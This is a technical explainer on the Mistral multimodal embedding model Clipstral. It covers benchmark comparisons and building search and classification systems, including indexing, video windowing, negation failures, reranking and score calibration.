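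The general-purpose score is the fairer comparison for someone who wants to embed an archive once and use it for search, classification and duplicate removal. Clipstral's vision tower takes only pixels, so each picture has one vector for all three tasks. Li and colleagues trained their model to classify by treating the picture and a classification instruction as the query and the class name as the document. Someone who had already embedded an archive for search would have to run that model on every picture again with the new instruction. The task-tuned score is fairer for a system that only sorts videos into categories, and the Qwen model has a small advantage there.

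### Accuracy for the size of the model

Mistral also claims that Clipstral pushes the Pareto frontier of accuracy against model size and latency, the time a model takes to respond. A model is on the size frontier if no smaller model is at least as accurate and no model of the same size is more accurate.

EmbeddingGemma 2, Clipstral and the larger Qwen model offer the best trade-offs between size and accuracy in image retrieval. Every other model in the test is larger and less accurate than at least one of these three. The smaller Qwen model, for example, has 72% more parameters than Clipstral and scores 2.7 points lower.

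Clipstral is on the frontier in all four groups, but that is a weak test. The smallest model in any comparison is on the frontier however badly it performs. A more useful measure is how much Clipstral improved on the best score among tested models no larger than itself:

| Task group | Best other model up to 1.24B | Its score | Clipstral | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image retrieval | EmbeddingGemma 2 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 4.4 |
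| Video retrieval | EmbeddingGemma 2 | 61.0% | 64.0% | 3.0 |
| Image classification | PE-Core-L (Meta) | 78.8% | 79.2% | 0.4 |
| Video classification | PE-Core-L | 52.5% | 57.0% | 4.5 |

The claim is strong for three groups but very weak for image classification, where PE-Core-L scores almost the same as Clipstral. PE-Core-L has 0.67 billion parameters, just over half as many as Clipstral, so someone who only needs to classify still images gains almost nothing from using the larger model.

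Parameter count is also a rough guide to how much computation a model needs. Clipstral sends a picture through only 409 million of its parameters, so on size alone it should need much less computation per picture than the smaller Qwen model, which sends pictures through a language model. But Clipstral probably divides the picture more finely. With 14-pixel patches, a picture 1,036 pixels square makes 5,476 tokens. In Li and colleagues' training setup, 1,280 tokens cover about 1.3 million pixels, so the same picture would take only about 1,050. Processing the extra tokens may take as much computation as the smaller network saves. Finding out which model is faster requires timing both on the same hardware at the intended resolution.

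The size comparison also leaves out vector length. Clipstral produces 1,024 numbers per item, the smaller Qwen model 2,048 and the larger one 4,096. At four bytes per number, the vectors for a million items take up 4.1, 8.2 and 16.4 gigabytes respectively. Users can shorten the Qwen vectors to save space, but this reduces accuracy somewhat.

### Resolution, long captions and 36 languages

Csákány reports that Clipstral's accuracy holds at all four resolutions, from 224 to 1,036 pixels. Other models, such as UniViTAR, have been more sensitive to input size. Li and colleagues tested their own model on selected high-resolution tasks from MMEB-V2. Its performance improved by less and less as they added tokens, then declined slightly at the highest setting. They suspect that very long inputs degrade its performance.

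Clipstral's accuracy stays stable on large inputs, but the extra pixels brought little benefit on these benchmarks, possibly because many of the test photographs are small. Those in MS-COCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs, are usually about 640 pixels wide, and enlarging one to 1,036 pixels adds no detail. High resolution alone is also not enough for recognizing tiny details. When Csákány tested small details in full high-resolution images with a new benchmark called V*-classification, every model evaluated scored within 10 points of chance.

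Clipstral also leads in retrieval with long captions. Part of that lead must come from other models' text limits, which cut off the end of a long caption. But Clipstral also beat the smaller Qwen model, which accepts up to 32,768 tokens and truncates none of the captions, so its lead isn't only due to accepting longer text.

Mistral tested search in many languages on XM3600 (Crossmodal-3600), a set of 3,600 photographs with captions in 36 languages. Clipstral averaged 59.7% and MetaCLIP 2 averaged 56.6%, according to *Mistral Clipstral* (Schock, 2026), a short news item written with AI tools from Mistral's announcement. Eight other scores in the article match the announcement, so these two are probably right as well.

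Clipstral scored 80.2% in general image retrieval but only 59.7% in the multilingual test. Cornelißen notes that Clipstral's scores for English and the other languages are close together in the multilingual test, so the lower score doesn't seem to come from the change of language. The test must be harder, probably because many of its captions are short enough to fit several of the photographs.

Clipstral's average over 36 languages is a poor guide to its score in any one of them. If it scored 20% in one language and about 61% in the other 35, the average would still be 59.7%. The 3.1-point lead over MetaCLIP 2 could come from a small advantage in every language, or from a lead of about 37 points in three languages and none in the rest. According to Cornelißen, Mistral gives no figure for German, so a German picture agency would have to test Clipstral on its own queries.

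### What the averages hide

The four main scores are averages of averages. The 37 benchmarks are split into four groups, or about nine per group. If the image retrieval group has nine, Clipstral's 2.7-point lead there over the smaller Qwen model adds up to about 24 points. Clipstral could be slightly ahead on all nine benchmarks, or far ahead on the long captions and behind on several others. The choice between the two models might depend on which is true.

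Each retrieval score also averages two tasks, finding a caption for an image and finding an image for a caption. On MS-COCO, Radford and colleagues' CLIP found a right caption for 58.4% of images but the right image for only 37.8% of captions. Finding a caption is easier because every image has five, and any of them counts as correct. The average, 48.1%, therefore overstates how often someone who types a sentence would get the right picture as the first result. Mistral's 80.2% may overstate Clipstral's accuracy for typed searches in the same way.

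The choice of tests matters as much as the averaging. On MMEB-V2, Li and colleagues measured 71.9% for their 2-billion-parameter model in video classification and 53.9% in video retrieval. On Mistral's benchmarks, the same model scored 57.8% in classification and 61.9% in retrieval, so which task it does better depends on the tests. Both results can be correct, because choosing among ten sports is much easier than choosing among hundreds of similar actions, and searching a few hundred clips is easier than searching thousands.

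Mistral's four groups leave out questions about pictures and searches for scanned pages, which make up 39 of the 78 datasets in MMEB-V2. This is reasonable, since Clipstral takes one input at a time and, as Cornelißen points out, Mistral excludes documents from the model's intended use. But the Qwen models handle both tasks, so the four scores are not an overall ranking for a buyer who needs either one.

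More comparisons would probably not produce an overall winner either. In *MIEB* (2025), a large benchmark of image embedding models, no model led in every task category. In Mistral's results, too, PE-Core-G ranks first in image classification but outside the top five in image retrieval.

The comparison includes no commercial models; Cornelißen gives the example of Google's Gemini Embedding. When Li and colleagues compared open and closed models on MMEB-V2 in January 2026, the larger Qwen model scored 77.8 overall and the best closed model 76.9. The smaller Qwen model scored 73.2, behind two closed models. A buyer therefore can't tell from Clipstral's lead over the smaller Qwen model whether Clipstral would beat a paid service.

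### Overlap with training data

A model can score well on a test because it trained on similar material, or even on the same pictures. Mistral's zero-shot protocol doesn't rule this out.

Li and colleagues illustrate the format of the Qwen models' training data with an example from MS-COCO, in which the model receives a photograph and three captions about baseball, only one of them correct. Retrieval benchmarks test almost exactly this task. MS-COCO has separate training and test pictures, so training on the former is not cheating. But it does teach a model how the caption writers describe things, which puts models without that training at a disadvantage. If MS-COCO is among Mistral's benchmarks, this training probably raised the Qwen scores.

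Clipstral's training data may also contain copies of test images, as large collections from the web often do. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for copies of images from 35 test datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The overlap changed no accuracy score by more than 0.6 points. If Clipstral's data resemble CLIP's in this respect, stray copies could easily explain the 0.1-point gap between Clipstral and MetaCLIP 2-bigG in image classification, but not a lead of two or three points in retrieval. Training on captions from the same source as the test can have a much larger effect.

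### Independent measurements

On 2 December 2026, two days after the release, Cornelißen looked for measurements of Clipstral published by anyone outside Mistral and found none. All the scores above for Clipstral, and for its rivals on the 37 benchmarks, come from Mistral. In its favour, Mistral published results in which Clipstral loses, and it ranked the Qwen model by the higher of that model's two scores. But a developer knows its own model best, and can prepare images for it more carefully than for 14 others.

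Clipstral's weights can be downloaded, so at least some of its results are easy to check. XM3600 is a good place to start because it has only 3,600 images. Immich, an open-source program for managing personal photo collections, publishes XM3600 results for other models, but they are not comparable with Mistral's because Immich averages recall@1, recall@5 and recall@10. Recall@5, for example, is the share of searches that return the right picture in the first five results. A model that scored 50%, 75% and 85% on the three measures would appear in Immich's table at 70%, well above Clipstral's recall@1 of 59.7%, even though it puts the right picture first less often than Clipstral does.

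## Running the model and searching a collection

A search system built on Clipstral loads the model, embeds the collection once, and stores the vectors. It then embeds each query and ranks the stored items. The first three steps take most of the computing time, and a mistake in them may require embedding the whole collection again.

### Loading the model

Mistral's model page has loading code for two Python libraries. Transformers is a general library for running neural networks, and sentence-transformers adds functions for embedding and comparing items, so it is usually the easier choice for search. A search of two photographs would look roughly like this:

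```python
from sentence_transformers import SentenceTransformer

model = SentenceTransformer(
    "mistralai/Mistral-Multimodal-Embed-1B",
    revision="COMMIT_HASH",
    trust_remote_code=True,
)
archive = model.encode_document(["photo1.jpg", "photo2.jpg"])
query = model.encode_query("a red bicycle against a wall")
scores = model.similarity(query, archive)
```

The library has separate functions for queries and documents because some models need a different instruction for each. According to Hugging Face, both functions do the same as the plain `encode` function for a model without instructions. Images and video need extra packages. `model.modalities` lists the input types the loaded model accepts.

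Before embedding a million pictures, it is worth embedding ten to check that each vector has 1,024 numbers and that each picture scores highest with its own caption. If the input is prepared wrongly, for example with an image's red and blue channels swapped, the program usually stores bad vectors without showing an error message.

The setting `trust_remote_code=True` lets Transformers download Python files from Mistral's repository and run them. Clipstral needs these files because it uses its own network design, which Transformers doesn't include. The files run with all the permissions of the user's account, so malicious code could copy private documents or steal passwords. Mistral is unlikely to publish such code, but someone who broke into its account could.

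The weights are a smaller risk than the Python files because Mistral supplies them as Safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and their labels. Some older formats can run code when a program opens the file. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on the Python files and check whether they open network connections, start other programs or read files unrelated to the model.

The review is only valid for the version that the reviewer read. The library loads the latest version by default, so the user should set `revision` to a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the repository. A version name is less strict because the owner can later move it to different files. The loading code for MBZUAI's *Omni Embed Mini 0.9B*, a small embedding model from a university in Abu Dhabi, uses the name "v1.0" for both the model and the processor, which prepares the model's inputs. Readers can also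 use the name to tell which published results belong to that version.

Pinning one repository may not pin everything a model loads. The first time MBZUAI's model loads, it fetches another 1.7 GB from a separate repository of Alibaba's Qwen models, and that repository can change independently. A good precaution is to download everything once, then run the saved copy on a machine or in a container without internet access, so that any hidden download fails visibly.

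### What hardware it needs

Clipstral's 1.24 billion parameters take up about 2.5 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. According to Schock, Mistral says the model can run on a single Nvidia H100 or H200, which are data-centre processors with 80 GB and 141 GB of memory respectively. The weights fill only about 3% of the H100's memory, so much cheaper hardware should also be able to run the model.

Two rival Qwen models give a rough idea of how much graphics memory Clipstral needs. Hugging Face recommends about 8 GB for the model with 2 billion parameters and about 20 GB for the one with 8 billion. Their weights take up about 4.3 and 16.3 GB, which leaves about 3.7 GB for the rest of the work in both cases. If Clipstral also needs 3.7 GB on top of its weights, the total is about 6.2 GB, and a graphics card with 8 GB would be enough for small batches of ordinary pictures.

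High-resolution video needs more memory. In Clipstral's spatio-temporal encoder, a clip of 16 frames at 1,036 × 1,036 pixels produces about 7.7 billion pairs of tokens. One table of attention weights for these pairs would take 15 GB, and a transformer layer usually computes several such tables in parallel. Even an H100 could run out of memory if the software stored them all. FlashAttention, a widely used method, computes attention in small blocks without storing the full table. Hugging Face shows how to switch it on for a Qwen model, but it works with Clipstral only if Clipstral's own code supports it. If not, shrinking the frames to 224 × 224 pixels cuts each table to about 34 MB.

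The two towers can run on different machines. The vision tower takes up about 0.9 GB and the text tower 1.6 GB. Once the archive is embedded, a server that accepts only typed queries needs just the text tower. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model designed to let users load only the encoders they need. With Clipstral, a developer may have to change the loading code to load just one tower.

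The text tower could run on an ordinary processor. A query of ten tokens takes fewer than 8 billion multiplications, or a fraction of a second. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels takes about 105 billion, because the vision transformer applies its 409 million parameters to each of 256 tokens. At 250 billion multiplications a second, one picture would take 0.4 seconds, but a million would take nearly five days. So a graphics processor is useful mainly for embedding the archive, and a company could rent one just for that job.

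### How long embedding takes

Nvidia's measurements of NV-CLIP, a model of the same general type, give a rough basis for planning. NVIDIA's *Performance* lists how many images per second different graphics processors handled in batches of 64, with images of 350 × 197 pixels and 16-bit arithmetic. The last column converts this into the time for a million images:

| Processor | Images per second | Time for a million images |
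|---|---|---|
| H100 | 249 | 67 minutes |
| RTX 4090 | 189 | 88 minutes |
| L40S | 180 | 93 minutes |
| A100 | 161 | 104 minutes |
| A10G | 104 | 160 minutes |

The H100 is only about 32% faster than the RTX 4090, a card for gaming PCs. Both versions of the H100 have the same score in the table, although one has considerably more computing power. This is probably because NVIDIA timed the whole request, including moving and preparing the images, and the graphics processor spent part of that time waiting. For small pictures, a faster disk or more CPU cores may therefore save more time than a better graphics card.

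Clipstral could be faster or slower than NV-CLIP, and larger pictures will take longer. A picture of 1,036 × 1,036 pixels is split into about 16 times as many patches as each one in Nvidia's test. Timing a thousand typical files, at the picture size and batch size of the real workload, gives a much better estimate than any published table. Batch size matters because the H100 took 0.26 seconds for a batch of 64, but a single picture would take more than a sixty-fourth of that.

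Video must also be decoded from a compressed file into frames, which adds work. NVIDIA reports that another of its embedding models processes 28.6 clips per second on an H100 and 16 on an A100, for 15-second clips in full HD. At those rates, a thousand hours of footage would take about 2.3 hours on the H100 and 4.2 on the A100. The test used 17 parallel processes, of which 11 decoded video and only two computed embeddings.

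### Storing and searching the vectors

Ten million Clipstral vectors take about 41 GB at 32 bits per number. The database should store each vector with the file's name, the model version and, if the vector comes from a video, the timestamp.

Rounding the numbers to 8 bits reduces the 41 GB to about 10 GB and changes the scores very little. In a vector of length 1 with 1,024 entries, a typical entry is about 1/32, or 0.03. If 256 levels cover the range from −0.125 to 0.125, they are about 0.001 apart, and the typical rounding error is 0.0003. Some errors raise the cosine and others lower it, so they mostly cancel, and the cosine changes by only about 0.0003.

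Keeping only the sign of each number takes one bit per number and reduces the total to 1.3 GB. This introduces an error of around 0.03 in the score, which is often enough to change the order of the results. A system can still use the signs to choose a few hundred candidates and then rank those with the full vectors from disk.

Keeping only the first part of each vector also saves space. Chen and colleagues designed EmbeddingGemma 2 for this. Shortening vectors this way works well when training has made the first few hundred numbers useful by themselves. A model without such training may lose much more accuracy, so rounding is the safer choice for Clipstral unless a test shows otherwise.

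An exact search compares the query with every vector, and its speed depends mostly on how fast the computer can read its memory. At 50 GB a second, a server needs 0.8 seconds to read 41 GB, which is acceptable for one user but not for a website with 100 searches a second. Searching a million vectors takes only 0.08 seconds, so many small archives need no index.

An approximate nearest-neighbour index saves time by comparing the query with only part of the collection. One common type sorts the vectors into clusters. Suppose the index divides ten million vectors into 4,000 clusters of about 2,500 each and stores each cluster's centre. It compares a query with the 4,000 centres, picks the 20 closest clusters and searches the roughly 50,000 vectors in them. That takes about 54,000 comparisons instead of ten million.

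The index misses a good match if the match lies just across a border, in a cluster it didn't search. Searching 100 clusters instead of 20 would find more of these matches but take almost five times as many comparisons. Another popular type, the graph index, links each vector to some of its near neighbours. The search follows these links towards the query, and a setting controls how many candidates it keeps as it goes. Keeping more candidates reduces misses but slows the search.

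An index's recall is the share of the true nearest vectors it finds, which is different from a model's recall@1. Errors from both reduce the final accuracy, so if the model would rank the right picture first for 80% of queries and the index finds that picture 95% of the time, users get it first for about 76%. An operator can measure the index's recall by running a few hundred real queries through both the index and an exact search. Comparing the results also shows whether a bad result comes from the index or the model.

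### Finding a short event in a long video

In one demonstration, Mistral searches robot footage for "a dropped package", an event that lasts a second or two. Clipstral uses 16 frames per clip, so if someone embeds a ten-minute recording as one clip, the frames are 37.5 seconds apart. A two-second event then has about a 5% chance of appearing in any of them, and if it doesn't appear, no query can find it.

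To find a moment in a video, a user can cut the video into short windows and embed each one separately. Two-second windows produce 1,800 vectors per hour of footage, which take up 7.4 MB. Each window's frames are an eighth of a second apart, close enough to show a package falling. The user can then go to the stored start time of the best-matching window.

Windows that follow one another without overlapping have a weakness, because a two-second fall will nearly always cross a border. One window might show the package slipping and the next show it landing. To guarantee that an event appears whole in at least one window, the windows must satisfy

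step ≤ window length − event length

where the step is the time from the start of one window to the start of the next. Four-second windows that start every two seconds meet this condition for a two-second event. They also make 1,800 vectors per hour, so they cost no more storage, and since each window has 16 frames whatever its length, they take about the same computation in the model. The frames are a quarter of a second apart, which leaves about eight for the fall. Neighbouring windows will often match the same event, so the software should show only the best of them.

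Short windows require more computation. At 16 frames per window, the 1,800 windows in an hour of footage contain 28,800 frames. If Clipstral processed frames as fast as NV-CLIP does on an H100, an hour of footage would take nearly two minutes and a thousand hours would take about 32 hours, not counting decoding or the spatio-temporal encoder. For a fixed camera, skipping windows in which nothing moves could avoid most of this computation.

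A search returns the nearest vectors even when the event never happened. It can also rank wrong clips above right ones. A thousand hours of video contain 1.8 million windows. If ten show a dropped package and one in 10,000 of the others scores higher than all ten, the user has to watch about 180 wrong clips before reaching a right one. At four seconds each, that takes 12 minutes, which is far better than watching a thousand hours, but the search would be a poor basis for an automatic alarm. The words "a dropped package" may also match a parcel placed on the floor, so "a package falling from a robot's gripper" is probably a better query.

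*SPARE* (2026) describes a system that uses stored clips to answer questions about a video stream. A retrieval model embeds each past clip once and ranks the clips for each later question, while a separate model interprets the video. In one configuration, both models share a visual encoder, and small adapter networks convert its output for the retrieval model. Only one encoder is then kept in memory, but each model still runs it on its own inputs.

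### Negation and word order

Some queries fail even when the index is exact and the windows are well chosen. A search for "a street without cars" may return streets full of cars. Captions usually describe what is in a picture, so a model trained on them links the word "cars" to pictures of cars much more strongly than it links "without" to the absence of cars.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tested how well models handle negation, using 79,000 examples in 18 variations that covered photographs, videos and medical images. Many models did no better than chance. Further training on millions of artificial captions with negations raised CLIP's recall on negated queries by about 10%. This still leaves many failures, and someone using a finished model needs a remedy that works without training.

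The simplest way to exclude something from a search is to describe the wanted picture in positive terms, such as "an empty street". If that fails, the software can search for "a street", compare each of the first 500 results with "a street full of cars" and "an empty street", and remove the pictures that are closer to the description with cars. This takes only a thousand extra comparisons with vectors that are already in the database.

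Queries about who does what to whom fail for a similar reason. "A dog chasing a man" and "a man chasing a dog" contain the same words. As with clips of a door opening and closing, a batch seldom contains both captions, so the model can do well in training without learning word order.

*Winoground* (2022), by Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, tests whether a model takes word order into account, using 400 sets of two pictures and two captions. The captions in each set have the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". CLIP matched both captions to the right pictures in only 10.5% of the sets, compared with 25% for random guessing and 88.5% for people. A model can score below chance if it prefers the same picture for both captions, because it then always gets one wrong. Clipstral is newer than CLIP and may do better,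 but it learned by the same general method.

Users can check for the problem in a real archive by running a query and its reversed version and comparing the first 50 results. If the archive has plenty of both scenes but the two lists are nearly the same, the model isn't distinguishing the roles. The same test works for colours, with "a red chair beside a blue table" and "a blue chair beside a red table".

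### Ranking pictures and text together

Clipstral can embed a newspaper's photographs and articles for a single search, but their scores aren't on the same scale. In shared embedding spaces, image vectors tend to gather in one region and text vectors in another, which researchers call the modality gap. In a Hugging Face example using the smaller Qwen model, the right captions for two photographs score only 0.51 and 0.67. Two texts on the same subject would typically score higher.

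Contrastive training allows the gap because lowering all the picture-caption cosines by the same amount doesn't change the loss. The gap does no harm when all the stored items are pictures, since it lowers all their scores by about the same amount.

In a collection that mixes images and text, an irrelevant text can rank above a relevant image. Suppose the first two numbers of a vector describe the subject, and the third is 0.6 for text and −0.6 for images. The query "a dog" has the vector (0.8, 0, 0.6), a photo of a dog (0.8, 0, −0.6), a photo of spaghetti (0, 0.8, −0.6) and a spaghetti recipe (0, 0.8, 0.6). All have length 1. The query's cosine is 0.28 with the dog photo, −0.36 with the spaghetti photo and 0.36 with the recipe. The two photos are in the right order, but the recipe ranks above the dog photo. In a real system with this problem, articles fill the first page of results and good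 photographs appear much further down.

Training a single network on both text and images doesn't remove the gap between them. *Pixel as the Common Language* (2026) compares a model that takes text and images in the usual way with one that first turns text into an image of the words. The experiment measured how much the distributions of caption and photograph tokens differed in each layer, using 1,000 photograph-caption pairs from MS-COCO. The difference started smaller and stayed smaller in the model that turned text into images. The test only measured tokens inside the network, so it doesn't show how much a ranking that mixes text and images would improve. Clipstral's towers share no layers, so a gap is likely there too.

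The safest remedy is to rank pictures and texts separately, then either show two lists or alternate between them. Another remedy is to subtract the average image vector from every image and the average text vector from every text, including the query. In the small example, this removes the third number, so the dog photo scores 1 and the recipe 0. Real gaps are less regular, so this method needs testing on the actual collection.

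The gap can also mislead someone tuning an index. A stored photograph used as a test query lies among the other photographs, so its nearest neighbours are probably in one or two clusters. A text query lies outside that region, and its nearest photographs may be spread over many clusters. An index that finds 98% of the nearest neighbours for photograph queries may find far fewer for text queries, so the test should include both.

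### How many combinations a vector can represent

Errors with negation and word order come from training, and better data might fix them. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025), Weller, Boratko and colleagues looked for a limit that would remain with any training data. They asked which sets of results a search can return when its vectors have a given length.

The limit is easy to see with two numbers per vector, where vectors of length 1 are points on a circle. The two points closest to any query are always next to each other. Four documents form six pairs, but only four of the pairs are neighbours. No query can return the first and third documents around the circle as its top two, so a user who needs both can't get them without also getting a wrong one.

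The general result uses a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, with +1 for relevant and −1 for irrelevant. The table's sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which dot products can reproduce all its signs. Weller and colleagues proved that a search system that ranks every relevant document above every irrelevant one for each query needs vectors with at least as many dimensions as the sign rank minus one. Sign rank can be arbitrarily high, so for any number of dimensions, there is some pattern of relevance that the vectors can't represent.

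To test this, the team dropped the language model and adjusted the vectors directly, using the known right answers. Every pair of documents had to be the top two results for some query. The team added documents until the optimisation failed, repeated this for vectors of various short lengths, and fitted a curve to the results. The curve gives a limit of about 4 million documents when extended to 1,024 numbers, the length of Clipstral's vectors.

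That figure is a long extrapolation, and it describes what the optimisation could find, which is less than what is mathematically possible. In exact arithmetic, five numbers are enough for every pair from a collection of any size. Give document number t the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). For documents a and b, choose the query whose dot product with this vector is

−(t − a)² (t − b)²

The result is 0 for a and b and negative for every other document, so those two always come first. However, this requires very precise numbers. Even with only five documents, the query for numbers 2 and 4 gives document 3 a cosine of −0.00009, barely below the 0 that documents 2 and 4 get. With thousands of documents, the differences would be lost to rounding errors. The same construction handles k relevant documents with 2k + 1 numbers, so a pattern that 1,024 exact numbers can't represent must include a query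 with at least 512 relevant documents.

Weller and colleagues also built a dataset called LIMIT, which has 50,000 short texts about people and the things they like. Each of its 1,000 queries, such as "Who likes apples?", has two right answers, and these answers cover nearly all pairs of 46 people. The best embedding models found less than 20% of the right answers in their first 100 results. In a smaller version with only the 46 relevant texts, they still missed some right answers in their first 20 results.

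Vector length can't be the main cause there, because by the team's own curve, about a dozen numbers are enough for all pairs of 46 documents, and the models had up to 4,096. The models had not learned to place the texts so that every combination could be retrieved, and further training on similar examples barely helped. In a Clipstral archive, queries that combine unrelated conditions, such as "photos with both the mayor and a bicycle", may fail long before the collection reaches 4 million items.

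### Reranking and keyword filters

A reranker can correct some of these errors because it processes the query and a candidate together. It can check whether the dog is behind the man or in front of him, whereas cosine similarity depends only on what the two towers encoded in their vectors. Running a reranker on a whole collection would take too long, so the usual method, as Hugging Face describes it, is to find a shortlist with the embedding model and reorder it with the reranker. At 50 milliseconds per comparison, reranking 100 candidates would take five seconds, while reranking ten million pictures would take nearly six days.

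Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, all 46 texts and 1,000 queries from the small version of LIMIT, and it answered every query correctly. The queries are therefore easy for a model that can read the texts and the query together. Li and colleagues' smaller Qwen model got better at image retrieval when it learned to imitate a reranker, so the reranker evidently had information about the order of results that the embedding model lacked.

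A reranker can't recover an item that is missing from the shortlist. If the right picture is among the first 100 for 90% of queries, even a perfect reranker can put it first for at most 90% of queries. A longer shortlist raises this limit but takes longer to rerank. The reranker also needs its own memory. Most of the multimodal rerankers that Hugging Face lists have about 2 billion parameters, and only the two Qwen models accept video.

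Applying a fixed cutoff to reranker scores can also give wrong results. In Hugging Face's example, the query describes a green car in front of a yellow building. The matching photo scores 0.94, but the same photo with the added text "A car in a European city" scores only 0.50. In another example, a different reranker scores a photo of a bee at 0.46 for the query "A green car". The order is right in both cases, but a rule that accepts everything above 0.4 would accept the bee photo.

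Keyword search helps with names, serial numbers and other exact terms. On the full LIMIT dataset, BM25, a standard formula that counts matching words and gives rare ones more weight, found more than 90% of the right answers in its first 100 results. LIMIT suits BM25 unusually well because the query and the right texts contain the same word. BM25 would miss a caption that says "bike" if the query said "bicycle", and it can't search pictures that have no text. An archive with captions, file names or readable signs can use both keyword and embedding search.

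Since a BM25 score and a cosine have different scales, adding them makes little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only the positions in the two lists:

score = 1/(60 + rank in list 1) + 1/(60 + rank in list 2)

A picture that comes third in both lists scores 2/63, or about 0.032. One that comes first by cosine but fortieth by keywords scores 1/61 + 1/100, or about 0.026, and so ranks lower. The constant 60 is a common choice that keeps a first place in one list from deciding the result.

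Filters on dates, places or camera numbers are stricter, because they remove everything that doesn't match. If only 1% of the archive comes from camera 7 and the software filters the first 100 results after the search, on average one will be left, even if camera 7 recorded dozens of good matches. The database should therefore apply the filter during the search, or select the camera's vectors first and compare the query with all of them. If the filter keeps 100,000 of ten million vectors, an exact search reads only 0.4 GB and takes less than a hundredth of a second.

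## Classifying images and video and detecting small details

An archive can also use the vectors it stores for search to classify its pictures. It needs no index for this, because even a thousand class descriptions take only a thousand comparisons per picture.

### Writing the class descriptions

The first step is to describe each class in the style of a caption, because the model learned from captions. "A photo of a cracked weld" will usually work better than "cracked". "A photo of a smooth, even weld" is safer than "a photo of a sound weld", because it describes something a camera can show, and few captions use "sound" to mean free of defects.

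Any single wording has quirks, so users often write several and average their vectors. OpenAI did this for CLIP, using templates that software fills in with each class name. *ILIAS* (2025), which introduced an image search benchmark, lists some of these templates, such as "a close-up photo of a" and "a photo of a dirty". Volkov, Kisel and colleagues note that combining wordings improved classification in earlier work. Templates should suit the real pictures. For example, "a dark photo of a" may help with pictures from a badly lit workshop but is pointless for studio pictures.

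With the model already loaded, the whole procedure is short:

```python
import numpy as np

classes = {
    "cracked": ["a photo of a cracked weld",
                "a close-up photo of a weld with a crack"],
    "good": ["a photo of a smooth, even weld",
             "a close-up photo of a neat weld"],
}
centres = []
for wordings in classes.values():
    v = model.encode(wordings, normalize_embeddings=True).mean(axis=0)
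    centres.append(v / np.linalg.norm(v))

photo = model.encode(["weld1.jpg"], normalize_embeddings=True)
scores = photo @ np.array(centres).T
label = list(classes)[scores.argmax()]
```

The division inside the loop scales each average back to length 1. The average of two vectors of length 1 has length 0.95 if their cosine is 0.8, but only 0.87 if it is 0.5. Without the division, a class would get lower scores just because its wordings were more varied.

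Adding detail to a description may do little. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) found that CLIP's choices depended mainly on the class name and much less on the descriptive details. If Clipstral behaves the same way, it will have trouble telling apart two long descriptions that both begin with "a weld" and differ only in their last few words. It would then be better to put the difference in the name itself, as in "a cracked weld".

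Video works the same way, with descriptions of actions such as "a person folding a cloth". In Mistral's tests, Clipstral was about 22 points less accurate on video than on still images. Software can split a long recording into short windows and classify each one separately. Averaging the scores over all windows identifies the main activity but hides brief events. If a ten-minute recording is split into 150 windows and a fall appears in one of them, that window counts for only 1/150 of the average, so the highest score for a fall in any window is a better guide to whether anyone fell.

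### Why 98% is not a probability

Suppose a photo has a similarity of 0.31 to the "cracked" description and 0.27 to the "good" one, so its label is "cracked". Many programs then multiply the similarities by 100, which gives 31 and 27, and apply a softmax to get percentages. The difference is 4 and e⁴ is about 54.6, so "cracked" gets 54.6/55.6, or 98%, and "good" gets 2%.

This calculation has some logic to it. *Assessing Multilingual Fairness in Pre-trained Multimodal Representations* (2021) describes CLIP's cosine as a measure of the log-odds that a picture and a text belong together, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that they do and the probability that they don't. The factor of 100 comes from dividing by CLIP's lowest permitted temperature, 0.01. But the percentages depend heavily on this factor. With a factor of 50, the same photo would be 88% "cracked", and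 at CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07 it would be 64%. A model's own final temperature is the natural choice, but even that was set for picking captions out of a training batch rather than for inspecting welds.

The softmax also uses only the difference between the scores. A photo of an empty workbench might score 0.15 and 0.11, and would also come out as 98% "cracked". The percentages have to add up to 100 even when neither description fits.

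Another problem is that the calculation treats both classes as equally common. If only one weld in 200 is cracked, the odds of a crack before looking at the photo are 1 to 199. Multiplying these by the model's odds of 54.6 to 1 gives 54.6 to 199, a probability of about 22%. So even if the model's 98% were exactly right for a balanced set of photos, nearly four out of five such alarms on the production line would be false.

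Labelled examples show how far off the figures are. If 200 photos get a figure near 98% and 150 of them turn out to have the right label, then 98% really means 75%. With a few hundred labelled photos, a user can correct the whole scale by fitting two numbers, a and b, in

probability of a crack = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × gap + b)))

where the gap is the "cracked" score minus the "good" score. The softmax is the special case with a = 100 and b = 0. If the best fit were a = 40 and b = −1, a gap of 0.04 would mean a 65% probability. The photos used for the fit must have roughly the same share of cracked welds as the production line, or b will be wrong.

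### Thresholds and "none of these"

With corrected probabilities, a user can set the threshold for human review by cost. If it costs €1 for a person to check a photo and €20 to get a label wrong, checking saves money on average for photos with more than a 5% chance of error.

Photos that belong to no class need a separate rule, and the simplest is to require a minimum similarity score. In a Hugging Face example that uses a model other than Clipstral, two matching text-image pairs score 0.39 and 0.49, and the mismatched pairs score 0.15 and 0.12. A cutoff of 0.25 would separate them, but with another model it might reject every photo.

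Users therefore have to set the cutoff by testing it on their own pictures, including some that fit none of the classes. Suppose a test set has 500 photos of welds and 200 of other things. A cutoff of 0.20 might keep 480 of the welds and let in 14 of the others, while 0.23 might keep 440 and let in two. The better choice depends on whether missing welds or letting in other photos causes more trouble. Some descriptions score higher than others with almost any picture, so each class may need its own cutoff.

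It also helps to add classes for images that are likely to turn up but don't fit the other classes, such as "an empty workbench", "a gloved hand" and "a blurred photo". A class described as "none of these" or "not a weld" will probably fail, because models of this kind handle negation badly.

### When to train a small classifier

Some classes are hard to put into words. A furniture maker may sort veneer into grades A and B by rules that no web caption has ever mentioned. If the company has a few dozen labelled photos of each grade, it can train a small classifier on their embeddings. The usual choice is a linear one, which computes

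score = w · x + b

where x is the photo's embedding, w is a list of 1,024 weights and b is a constant. A positive score means grade A and a negative one grade B. Training takes seconds on an ordinary computer, since the embeddings already exist and Clipstral itself doesn't change.

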